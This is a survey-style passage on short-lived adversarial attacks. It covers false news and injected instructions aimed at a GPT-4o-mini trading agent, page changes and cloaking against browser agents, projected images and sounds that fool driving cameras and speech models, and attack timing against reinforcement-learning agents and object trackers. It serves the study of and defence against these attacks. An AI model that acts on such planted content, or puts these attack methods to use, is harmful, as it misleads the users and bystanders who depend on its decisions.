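*Fake News, Real Crashes* tests how trading agents based on language models respond to false statements. Its main agent uses GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold one of 15 US shares. The attacker can only post text in public places that the agent's news feed covers. Over about 10,000 decisions, invented news changed the agent's action 62 per cent of the time, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions worked only 14 per cent of the time.

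Two of the invented stories, each about 30 words long, changed the decision for all 15 shares. A story that had always changed the decision never did so once it had no named source or sign of urgency, even though its claim was the same. The AP tweet had both, since it came from the agency's own account and began with "Breaking".

The attack's success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false set of market indicators succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the agent was about to hold, but 12 per cent when it was about to buy. An attacker who can't see the agent's plans therefore faces some of the same uncertainty as one who alters a price without knowing what the program will do.

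A more capable model helped only against some types of false information. False factual claims still succeeded 93 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better. The ability to recognise a Cyrillic letter, which o3 showed, does not help here because the only thing wrong with the text is that it is untrue.

These percentages count changed decisions, not money lost, so they cannot be compared directly with the results of Rizvani and colleagues' simulation.

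### Web pages that change before an agent acts

A browser agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites for a person, for example to buy a ticket. The agent looks at the page, decides what to do and then clicks. The decision can take several seconds, and the page may change before the agent clicks. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem, after similar faults in which one program checks a file and another replaces it before the first opens it.

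Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem precisely. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, s_u its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is exposed when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as a new advertisement elsewhere on the page. In one of their tests, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, but $700 by the time it clicks. If the seller always meant to charge $700, the $500 price is a perturbation that lasts just long enough for the agent to decide.

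The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten agents failed both when a price or other value changed and when something expired, such as a one-time password. Three avoided errors caused by layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, so they can still find it after it moves. Agents that click at a position on the screen may hit whatever has taken the button's place.

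Layout changes also happen without an attacker. On the Forbes home page, for example, a late-loading advertisement can cover the spot where an agent was about to click.

Warning one of the agents to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The researchers then added a monitor that recorded changes while the agent was deciding and stopped the click if it found any. The agent had previously failed in all 14 cases, but with the monitor it failed in none, over ten runs of each case. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

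About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check and the click. If the agent takes ten seconds to decide, the monitor makes the period of exposure about 77 times shorter. It also makes an attack harder to time, because the attacker cannot tell from the website when the agent will finish deciding.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many websites change often for innocent reasons, so the monitor causes unnecessary stops. It also detects only changes that occur after the agent has looked at the page. If the page already shows a false price and keeps it until after the click, the monitor detects no change and the purchase goes ahead.

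The same gap can open between steps of a longer task. An agent might check a shared calendar, do something else and then book a meeting in a slot that someone has since taken. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) provides 66 tasks for testing agents for this weakness. Each task has at least two dependent steps, and the set covers banking, travel, messaging and office work. A monitor that covers only the seconds before one click would miss a change made between two earlier steps.

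### Pages that show agents different content

A website can also mislead an AI agent without changing its page over time. *A Whole New World* (2025) considers sites that send harmful content to agents and an ordinary page to human visitors. This extends cloaking, an older practice in which a site identifies its visitor and chooses what to send. Some site owners have used cloaking to show search engines a more favourable page, and others to hide malicious pages from security companies.

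Cloaking works only if the site can recognise agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that not all browsing agents identify themselves, but their behaviour can reveal them. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers recorded visits to their test site by agents built with six different frameworks. No single feature was enough to tell agents, automated crawlers and people apart, but a classifier that combined the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page did so with 100 per cent accuracy.

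The researchers wanted to help websites control unwanted data collection, but a dishonest site could use the same information for cloaking. The perfect accuracy was measured on one site with six frameworks and may not hold elsewhere, particularly against agents designed to resemble people. It also doesn't show how many real sites treat agents differently.

A cloaked page may stay up for months, but it looks like a brief change to someone who investigates a bad decision, opens the page and finds nothing wrong. Re-reading the page before acting doesn't help, because the site recognises the agent again and sends the same false content. Detecting the difference would require comparing what the agent received with what an ordinary visitor sees.

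## Brief light, sound and signal attacks on sensors

An attacker who cannot break into a data connection or edit a web page may still be able to change what a camera or microphone picks up. A projector, roadside screen or loudspeaker can send a false signal from outside the system, and the sensor passes it on as ordinary data.

### How a signal becomes model input

A camera collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and turns the total into one frame. It needs less time in brighter light. One camera that Lovisotto and colleagues used for *SLAP* exposed each frame for 33 milliseconds at 120 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) and for 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. For comparison, their lecture theatre had 180 lux under normal lighting, and a clear day at sunset gives about 400. At 30 frames a second, a new frame begins every 33 milliseconds, so a camera with a 9-millisecond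 exposure collects no light for nearly three-quarters of the time. A very short flash can fall between two exposures.

Let T be the time between frames, e the exposure and L the length of the flash. If the attacker can't tell when each exposure starts, the chance that the flash covers at least one whole exposure is

(L − e) / T, for L between e and T + e.

With the 9-millisecond exposure, a 20-millisecond flash covers a whole exposure about one time in three, and a 43-millisecond flash always does. A flash that covers only part of an exposure leaves a fainter image. Cameras also take time to adjust, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that a projected colour took a few frames to reach a stable value.

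The software can also add a delay, because a driving system may wait until it has found a sign in several frames before it reacts. An attack has to outlast all these delays, but it can still end before a person looks. A driver can see a picture on a billboard in half a second, but only if the driver is already looking there.

A microphone takes thousands of readings a second, so it rarely misses a sound completely. The model processes these readings in longer stretches called windows, and the attacker's sound has to fall in the same window as the speech it alters. When the speech is live, the attacker doesn't know when the speaker will start or what they will say.

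### Patterns projected onto a stop sign

*SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations") projects a pattern onto a stop sign to keep an approaching car from detecting it. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the sign but no physical contact, and can switch the pattern on for one chosen car. A sticker would affect every car that passed, and passengers would soon notice that cars were ignoring the sign. Later projection studies adapted SLAP's method.

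A projector can only add light to what the surface already reflects, so most projections onto the red part of a stop sign come out as shades of red, whereas a sticker can be black or white. The researchers measured which colours they could produce on the sign, then searched by computer for a pattern that lowered a model's confidence in the stop sign across many simulated distances, angles and backgrounds.

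They attacked four neural networks whose internal details they knew. Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN are object detectors, which locate objects in a whole image. Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN are classifiers, which name a traffic sign that other software has already cut out of the image. The indoor tests used phone videos taken from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side, at five light levels. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each network missed the sign at three of those levels.

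| Network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolov3 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 17.8 |
| Mask-RCNN | 97.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 99.9 | 48.0 | 7.2 |
| Lisa-CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.5 |

The paper's tests of defences give somewhat higher figures for the two classifiers in brighter light, such as 69.1 per cent for Lisa-CNN at 600 lux, but the trend is the same. A sunny day reaches about 18,000 lux, so the attack is practical only around dawn and dusk or under dark cloud. Mask-RCNN resisted the attack best, sometimes recognising a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone, but it took up to 14 times as long as Yolov3 to process a frame.

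The researchers also drove a car towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour and about 120 lux. They filmed from inside the car and ran the networks on the video. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, the two classifiers missed it in every frame and the two detectors missed it in over 77 per cent of frames. The researchers reused the patterns computed for the indoor tests, so an attacker could prepare a set in advance and pick whichever suited the light.

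The attack is called short-lived, but in these tests the pattern stayed on throughout each recording. At the speeds used in the road test, the car took about three or four seconds to cover the measured stretch. The results show that an attacker can control when the pattern appears, but they do not establish how briefly it could appear and still work.

Lovisotto and colleagues also submitted frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose model they could not inspect. They used only frames taken within 6 metres of the stop sign, because the service usually missed even an unaltered sign from farther away. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in every frame with a pattern made for Yolov3 or Mask-RCNN, and in 72 to 77 per cent of frames with a pattern made for either classifier. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 16 to 24 per cent of frames, and some of these misses may have been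 ordinary errors.

They then tested three defences on the classifiers. SentiNet looks for a small area of the image, such as a sticker, that has an unusually strong effect on the output. The projected pattern covers the whole sign, and got past SentiNet in about 95 per cent of frames. Randomly resizing and padding the input didn't help either, and at 600 lux it raised Gtsrb-CNN's misses from 13 to 51 per cent.

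Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, worked far better. At 120 lux, it cut Gtsrb-CNN's misses from nearly 100 to 20 per cent and Lisa-CNN's from 100 to 0.06 per cent. It lowered each network's accuracy on normal images by less than half a percentage point. At 300 lux, however, Gtsrb-CNN's misses fell only from 57 to 48 per cent. The attacker in these tests also did not redesign the pattern after the defender retrained the network, though a real attacker could try to do so.

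### Projection onto a three-dimensional object

Unlike a pattern on a flat stop sign, one projected onto a car bends with the bodywork and looks different from each side. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) added a model of this distortion. They projected patterns onto a one-tenth-scale toy car indoors and tried to hide the car from Yolov3 and Mask R-CNN. They again knew the internal details of both models.

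The headline success rate of "up to 100%" was for Yolov3 at 100 lux, viewing the car from almost directly behind at certain distances. Averaged over all the viewing angles at 1.5 metres, the rate was 59 per cent at 100 lux and 23 per cent at 500 lux. Yolov3 never missed the car at that distance without the projection, so the attack caused all of these misses.

The effect on Mask R-CNN was much smaller. At 100 lux, it missed the car in 46 per cent of frames with the attack pattern, compared with 26 per cent without it. At 500 lux, it missed the car less often with the pattern (18 per cent) than without it (25 per cent).

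The scale model also makes the attack easier than it would be on a road. Zhou and colleagues treat 1.5 to 2.5 metres in the model as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres on a road. But a full-size car has about 100 times the surface area, so the same projector would light it only a hundredth as strongly. The researchers acknowledge that the attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, such as parked cars and traffic cones, and that movement might limit it to a few seconds.

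### Phantom images and commercial driver assistance

A simpler attack shows the car an ordinary picture of a stop sign or a pedestrian. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the model recognises the picture correctly and its only mistake is to treat it as a real object. *MobilBye* (2019) describes an early version, in which a drone-mounted projector would show false traffic signs to a Mobileye, a commercial device that recognises signs and warns the driver.

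In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how briefly such a picture could appear. An ADAS, or advanced driver-assistance system, is software that warns the driver or takes over part of the driving. They used a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware. They called their false objects phantoms.

To find the shortest duration that worked on the Tesla, the researchers projected a stop sign onto a screen two metres in front of the car, using 24-frame-per-second video. The sign appeared for one frame in the first video, two in the next, and so on up to a full second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. If they played each video once, this result covers 105 appearances, most at durations close to the limit. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s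 Autopilot*, a reprinted *WIRED* report, an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye.

They then tried the attack on a moving car (*Demo*; Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021). They inserted a stop sign into a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a television in the middle of a campus road to imitate a hacked billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped suddenly.

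Accounts differ on how long that sign was visible. *Demo* gives nine frames and 500 milliseconds, which would mean 18 frames a second, slower than normal video. At 24 frames a second, nine frames last 375 milliseconds. Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds on the project's website, which matches the figure for the Mobileye and may be a mix-up between the two systems. All three figures are half a second or less, but the shortest time needed to stop a moving Tesla is still uncertain.

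In another test, they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road. The Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles an hour, although *WIRED* reported that it stopped.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance and should have found nothing where the pedestrian appeared. *Demo* concludes that the car relied on its camera when the sensor readings conflicted. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, since ignoring a real pedestrian is worse than braking for a false one.

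Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security architecture at the self-driving company Cruise, told *WIRED* that the attack would not work on most fully autonomous cars, because they use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Nassi replied that a car that ignored anything its other sensors did not confirm would probably have some accidents. The researchers did not test a car with lidar. Miller's argument is strong for pedestrians, because lidar would show that the road was empty. It is weaker for signs, because a billboard is a solid object and lidar does not detect the image on it, so the car would need to work out that the sign was part of a larger screen.

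Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. But a driver can't prevent a stop that the car has already begun, and may not know what caused it.

### Half a second of sound

Early audio attacks mixed the false signal into a recording in advance, so the two lined up exactly. In *AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead plays a sound of about half a second from a nearby loudspeaker while someone is talking.

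Let x be the speech, n its length, δ the added sound, l the length of that sound, and τ the delay before it starts. The model f gives a probability for each possible label, such as a speaker's name or a command, and chooses the most probable. The attacker wants it to choose a particular label y wherever the sound falls:

argmax f(x[t] + δ[t − τ]) = y, for every τ from 0 to n − l.

Li and colleagues searched for a sound that made y probable on average over many delays and speech samples, so that one sound can work on words the attacker has never heard. They also shaped it to resemble background noise such as birdsong or a car horn, so a listener might hear it without finding it suspicious.

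The attack targeted a speaker-recognition model called X-vectors and a speech-command model from Google. It succeeded on average in over 89 per cent of attempts indoors and 76 per cent inside vehicles with loud engine and road noise. Both models choose from a fixed list of labels. A system that transcribes whole sentences is harder to control, because half a second of sound overlaps only a word or two.

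*PhantomSound* (2023) describes an attack that queries the system and uses its answers, without access to the model's internals. The attack inserts single speech sounds of 50 to 300 milliseconds, which mostly fit within one word (about 281 to 387 milliseconds). Because the attacker needs time to react, the attack allows for timing errors by averaging the result over several possible positions. Each extra position requires another full set of queries.

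The more recent *GhostPrefix* (2026) notes that most attacks that add sound to speech assume exact alignment, which breaks down on live audio. It proposes one reusable sound that goes before the speech and doesn't have to be aligned with individual words, and tests it on several kinds of speech-recognition system, including those built on language models. The attacker can use it either to cause errors or to force a chosen transcript. On live speech, the attacker would still have to play the sound before the speaker begins.

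### A patch that works only when triggered

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combines a printed patch with a brief sound. The patch can stay by the road for weeks while cars pass it normally. To attack one car, the attacker plays a sound that disturbs the motion sensors in its camera. The camera's stabilisation system corrects for movement that isn't happening, which blurs the image, and the blurred patch fools the model.

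The patch can hide a real object, make a model detect one that isn't there, or change how a classifier labels it. In simulation, these attacks succeeded on average 88.4, 91.9 and 85.7 per cent of the time, respectively, counting only cases in which the patch also had no effect without the trigger. Success rates varied widely between objects. One classifier could be made to output "traffic light" over 99 per cent of the time, but "trolleybus" only 0.04 per cent.

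Ordinary driving also blurs images, which could trigger a badly designed patch by accident. In simulations, the blur from driving at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour never triggered the patch being tested, and other vibrations triggered it about 1 per cent of the time.

The road tests used a small experimental vehicle with a smartphone on the front. Zhu and colleagues drove it towards the patch on closed roads and ran three object detectors on the recorded video. The success rates were 100 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 86.4 per cent for creating one. These figures come from the best 150 consecutive frames of each drive, about five seconds at 30 frames a second, so the rate over a whole approach may be lower. The sound worked only within about 6 metres.

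### Access, commercial tests and traces

| Study | Duration of the false signal | Attacker's access | Commercial system tested | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | While the projector is on; a few seconds in the road test | Line of sight to the sign; the model or a similar one | Google Vision, using recorded frames | An unaltered sign |
| Zhou and colleagues | While the projector is on | Line of sight to the object; the model; an identical object to prepare with | None | An unaltered object |
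| Nassi and colleagues | About 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | A projector or control of a screen | Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630 | Nothing on the road; the altered video, if it still exists |
| Li and colleagues | About 0.5 seconds | A loudspeaker near the microphone; the model | None; two research models | A recording, if the device keeps one |
| Zhu and colleagues | While the sound plays | A patch in view; a nearby sound source; a camera of the same type; the model or a similar one | None | A printed patch that has no effect without the sound |

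Nassi and colleagues state that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. This is true of the road, but a hacked billboard could still hold the altered advertisement and records of the break-in. Any video saved from the car's camera may also show the false image. A projected pattern leaves fewer records outside the car than a hacked billboard does, because it doesn't pass through anyone else's computer.

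The triggered patch could also mislead an investigator. If they photographed it and ran the photograph through the car's model, they would get a normal result. To discover the attack, they would have to suspect the blur as well as the patch.

### Whether a moving camera defeats the attack

In 2017, Lu and colleagues objected that even a fixed sticker on a sign causes errors in only some of a moving camera's frames. The sticker's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches, and a pattern that works at one distance may fail at another. If the car recognises the sign correctly in enough of the other frames, the attack has no effect.

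The *SLAP* road test partly addresses this objection. The classifiers missed the sign in every frame, so the objection fails for them, at least at low speed and in dim light. The result for the detectors is less decisive, because they missed the sign in just over 77 per cent of frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second would record about 100 frames over the same approach, and a detector would still recognise the sign in roughly 23 of them. If the car acts after three correct frames in a row and the errors are independent, it would find the sign about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster at certain distances, which could make the attack more or less successful.

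The objection is much weaker when the attacker wants the car to see something false. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool nearly every frame until it is too late to stop, but a false sign has to appear only long enough to trigger the brakes. The Tesla tests show that about half a second can be enough on a moving car whose own software decides when to act. A phantom is also a normal picture of a sign, so it doesn't depend on a delicate pattern that fails at the wrong angle. Some driving systems track objects from frame to frame, and a few false frames may leave errors in that record after the image is gone.

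The commercial tests are about six years old. Tesla's hardware was the latest version at the time, but later cars may react only to an image shown for longer, or not react at all. In the *SLAP* and *TPatch* tests, the researchers ran the models on recorded video, so no car acted on the models' output.

None of these experiments used a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models plan a short series of movements from a single image, so one false frame could affect several movements before the robot takes another image. However, an office has about 500 lux of light, and the projected patterns in *SLAP* were already losing much of their effect at that level. A false picture on a nearby screen would not have this problem, but the driving tests cannot show whether a robot would act on it.

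## Timing, and why a brief change can have lasting effects

A brief perturbation does the most harm if it arrives just before an important decision. Most research on choosing that moment is in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, such as points in a video game. Each action changes the agent's next input, so one wrong move can affect the rest of the game.

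### Attacking only at critical moments

An early attack on game-playing agents altered every image they received. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed altering images only when the choice of action matters. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the paddle's movement has no effect while the ball is far away. In their example, altering the image at step 25 changed nothing, but altering it at step 84, as the ball came close, made the agent move the paddle the wrong way and miss.

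To find such moments, the attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The preference is

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over all the available actions. If the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88. If it gives them 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, c is 0.05. The attacker alters the image when c is at least β, a threshold chosen in advance, and designs the change so that the agent takes its least preferred action. Some agents estimate the future reward of each action instead of giving probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first convert the estimates into probabilities.

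Ideally, the attacker would find the best set of steps to attack. Let b_t be 1 if the attacker alters step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the lowest total reward subject to

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

where L is the length of the game and Γ is a much smaller limit on attacked steps. There are 2^L combinations to consider, too many to search, so Lin and colleagues use the threshold instead. It controls the number of attacked steps only indirectly, and an attacker who sets β too low may reach the limit before the best moment comes.

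In tests on agents trained by two standard methods in five Atari games, altering the image at 25 per cent of the steps reduced the reward, on average, as much as altering it at every step. A game of 1,000 steps would still require 250 altered images.

The preference score also considers only the current step, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker first trains a model to predict how the game will continue. At each step, the attacker considers every sequence of N wrong actions and predicts the state M steps later, both with and without the attack. The damage is

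D = |T(s′) − T(s)|,

where s′ and s are the two predicted states and T measures how bad a state is. For a simulated racing car, T is the distance from the centre of the road. In one example, no attack at step 36 promised enough damage, but at step 64 the attacker found one that would put the car in danger by step 67.

This attack needed one altered step in the racing simulator and two in each of the Atari games Pong and Breakout. A second version, which trains an adversary to find the critical moments itself, needed fewer than five steps in four simulated movement tasks. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 25 per cent above, because Lin and colleagues measured the reward lost over a whole game, and a missed ball in Pong gives the opponent only one of the 21 points needed to win. The attacker must know how the agent chooses its actions, and the first version needs a measure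 of damage designed for each task.

More recent studies identify critical moments in other ways. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a state critical if replacing the agent's action with a random one sharply lowers its overall performance. This measures the damage directly, whereas a strong preference only suggests it. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes an attack during training that targets the steps where the agent's two estimates of future reward differ most, and falsifies the reward in only some of them to avoid a regular pattern. This is poisoning, but an attacker on a live feed could vary the timing in the same way.

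Some recent work does not limit the number of steps attacked. *CIVA* (2026) reduced an agent's reward in Pong by 85.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the next-best attack, but it alters frame after frame from step 200 onwards. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a few altered frames could do.

### Choosing the moment without seeing the future

An attacker on a live feed cannot go back to an earlier input. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting trade-off. An attacker who acts at once knows nothing about the input, while one who waits until the end knows everything but has nothing left to change. If x_t is the input at time t and d is the delay in computing and sending a change, the change at time t can depend only on

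x_1, x_2, …, x_{t−d−1}.

They tested this on a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise and had to decide when to play each one while the person was still speaking. The researchers first computed good timings using the complete recordings, then trained a neural network to predict those timings from the part of the recording available so far.

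The attack changed the model's answer in up to 90.5 per cent of cases when it had the complete recording, and in up to 43.5 per cent when it had only the part received so far. In the second case, it still did clearly better than randomly timed noise. In one example, the network had played three of the five bursts before its estimate of the best times stabilised.

The lack of future audio may explain only a small part of this gap. The network's timings were off by 0.114 seconds on average, and by 0.109 seconds even with the full recording. A better network might therefore close much of the gap. However, the best result used the loudest noise, and the researchers added it to recordings digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker.

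The attacker also needs time to compute each change. *ROOM* (2022) notes that the usual methods are too slow for fast audio and video, so a just-in-time attacker has to predict the next input and finish computing the change before that input arrives. *CIVA* cuts the computing time for each frame to roughly a tenth by adjusting 32 numbers instead of 12,288 pixel values.

An attacker with only one or two attempts must also decide whether to act now or wait for a better moment. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy for a single choice is to reject the first 37 per cent (1/e) of candidates, then take the next one who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37 per cent of the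 time. Over 14 months, or about 290 trading days, an attacker following this rule would watch for about 107 trading days before considering an attack.

An attacker allowed k attempts keeps a list of the k most promising inputs seen during the watching period. After that period, the attacker alters any input that beats the lowest entry on the list, updates the list, and stops after k attempts. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that with two attempts, this rule achieves on average at least 42.7 per cent of the value available to someone who could see the whole stream in advance. With four attempts, the guarantee rises to 47.7 per cent.

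In practice, the rule often did much better. The table shows how often ten attacks fooled image classifiers that the attacker could not inspect. The attacker used a similar model to judge each image and altered it with a simple, fast method.

| Images and classifier | Random timing (%) | Rule for live streams (%) | Full hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 64.1 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
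| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1 | 68.2 | 80.0 |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 60.7 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 31.9 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, ordinary training | 66.0 | 96.0 | 98.7 |

Choosing when to attack helped the attacker most against the classifiers with adversarial training. Few attacks on the handwritten digits worked, but an attacker could identify the images on which they would. A defence that stops 98 per cent of randomly timed attacks may therefore offer much less protection against an attacker who can wait for those images.

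The rule did not always beat random timing. With a more elaborate method of altering the ordinary classifier's digits, it succeeded 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for random timing. In the same test with 100 attacks, choosing with full hindsight succeeded less often than random timing (49.8 against 67.2 per cent). This should be impossible if hindsight picks the best images, so those figures may contain an error.

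The theory also assumes that inputs arrive in random order, which market prices do not. If price swings grow during the year, an attacker who sets a standard based on the quiet early months will set it too low and act too soon. Each image in these tests is a separate problem, so altering one has no effect on the next. An attacker targeting a trading program or a moving car has to judge what will happen after the altered input. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the effects of an attack may take several steps to appear.

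### Sliding windows and averages

The simplest way for an effect to outlast its cause is a sliding window, in which a model rereads its most recent inputs at every step. The Atari agents read the last four images, so one altered image is part of four successive inputs. A false price in a 50-day window enters 50 forecasts if it isn't corrected. Its influence may vary as the price moves back through the window, but ends on day 51.

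An attacker may want to concentrate the changes on the inputs that matter most. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) allows for this by limiting only the average size of the changes over time. The attacker can barely change most inputs and make a much larger change to a critical one.

An average is a window that gives every value the same weight. The headline-trading program of Rizvani and colleagues smooths each company's daily news score s_t in this way:

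S_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−6}) / 7.

In the test on Nvidia's headlines of 1 August 2024, hidden text lowered the day's mean score by 1.39. The paper describes this fall using the symbol for the weekly average, but that average falls by only a seventh as much, or 0.20, and stays that much too low for seven days. If the program counts trading days, the last affected day is Friday 9 August.

Averaging makes the error smaller but spreads it over more days, so it can affect more decisions. With a weight of 0.01 on news, a shift of 0.20 lowers the program's combined score by 0.002. If the program buys when the score is above 0.005, this stops only purchases with a clean score between 0.005 and 0.007. Without averaging, the score would fall by 0.014 on a single day, which would stop any purchase with a clean score up to 0.019. If scores are spread evenly over this range, the expected number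 of changed decisions is the same in both cases. A longer average therefore makes the attack harder to notice on any one day, but not necessarily less harmful.

### Stored state, and when errors fade or grow

Some models don't reread old inputs but keep a running summary and update it at each step. An error in such a summary has no fixed end. In the simplest case, each update multiplies the error by a constant factor a. If the error starts at e_0, then after n clean steps it is

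e_n = a^n · e_0.

The error fades if a is between 0 and 1, stays the same if a is 1, and grows if a is greater than 1. (If a is negative, the error also changes sign at every step, and its size follows the same rule.)

| Factor a | Error after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% of the original | about 0.0001% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
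| 1.1 | 161% | 673% | about 11,700% |

A smoothed average that keeps 90 per cent of its old value and takes 10 per cent from the new input has a factor of 0.9, so an error halves in six to seven steps. Unstable systems have a factor above 1. For example, if someone balancing a stick on a fingertip doesn't correct a slight lean, the lean grows until the stick falls.

In real models, the factor usually changes from step to step, so the error after n steps depends on the product of all n factors. The error may grow for a while and then fade, or the reverse. Growth eventually stops because outputs have limits. For example, a steering wheel can turn only so far, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

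The LSTM in the two trading studies keeps a running summary only while it reads one 50-day window. If it starts the next forecast with an empty summary, as such models usually do, an error in the summary cannot carry over to that forecast. An LSTM in a speech or control system that carries its summary forward indefinitely could retain an error for much longer.

An error that fades quickly can still have a permanent effect if the system acts on it before it fades. With a factor of 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the error remains after seven steps, but an order the program sent at the first step remains in effect.

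### How a few frames can displace a tracked object

A self-driving car's software follows nearby objects by linking the objects detected in successive video frames into tracks. Each track stores an object's estimated position and velocity. A standard method called a Kalman filter first predicts where the object will be in the next frame. Then, if the detector finds an object close to that position, the filter moves its estimate towards the detected position and adjusts the velocity.

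*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses this correction to send a track in the wrong direction. An altered patch on a car makes the detector miss the car's true outline and report a false one slightly to the side. The false outline has to overlap the predicted position enough for the software to match it to the same car. The filter then estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the detector works normally again, the true outline may be too far from the new prediction to match, and the false track continues without it.

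Suppose the false outline is 20 pixels too far to the left, and the filter applies half of that error to the position and a fifth to the velocity. The position is now wrong by 10 pixels and the velocity by 4 pixels a frame. If nothing corrects the track, the position error grows to 50 pixels after ten more frames and 250 after sixty. The velocity error stays constant, like a factor of 1 in the table above, but it adds 4 pixels to the position error every frame. If the software matches the true outline to the track again, both errors shrink.

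Two settings determine how long the attack's effects last. The software deletes a track after R frames without a match, and it creates a new one only after detecting an object in H frames. For a camera at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues use recommended values of 60 for R and 6 for H. The false track then survives for two seconds after the attack, and the real car is missing from the list of tracked objects for a fifth of a second.

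The attack needed two to three consecutive altered frames on average, and three were nearly always enough. With a single frame, it succeeded in 50 or 30 per cent of cases, depending on the filter's setting for noise in the detector's measurements. Hiding the car from the detector for three frames worked at most 25 per cent of the time, because the old track continued as if the car were still there. The attacker would have to hide the car for 60 consecutive frames to erase the track reliably.

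Deleting tracks slowly protects against an attacker who hides objects, but it also makes a false track last longer. Jia and colleagues found that the attack needed about the same number of frames at other settings, including an R of 5 and an H of 2, but with those values the false track would last only a sixth of a second. They say that deployed systems often use smaller values than recommended. If so, the effect on a real car could last much less than two seconds.

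The consequences also depend on where the false track goes. In one scenario, a parked car seems to pull out into the road, and a false obstacle that lasts two seconds could cause emergency braking. In the other, the car ahead seems to leave the road, and the software takes a fifth of a second to track the real car again. At 50 kilometres an hour, the following car travels less than three metres in that time. The lapse could matter at close range, but it gives the following car little time to accelerate or steer into danger.

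The researchers chose 20 suitable clips from 100 randomly selected driving videos and altered them by computer. They counted an attack as successful if the software no longer matched the real car to any track once the attack stopped. No vehicle acted on the result, but the experiment shows that a camera attack can matter even if most frames are correct. This weakens the objection that a moving camera gives the software many chances to recognise an object.

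### Actions that change the portfolio

Once a program acts on a false input, correcting its data and its memory does not undo the action. The Pong agent has still lost the point, and the trading program still owns different shares. In Apruzzese and Rizvani's price experiment, one changed trade had a lasting effect. This is an example of path dependence, in which later results depend on earlier choices as well as current conditions.

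Suppose a trading program has $1 million, of which $100,000 is in cash. In the clean run, it spends the cash on share A on Monday and cannot afford share B on Tuesday. In the altered run, a false headline stops it from buying A, so it buys B. From Wednesday onwards, the data and forecasts are identical in both runs. If A rises by 3 per cent over the next month and B falls by 2 per cent, the altered run is $5,000 behind. When the program sells its shares, it has a different amount of cash in each run and may again be able to afford different shares.

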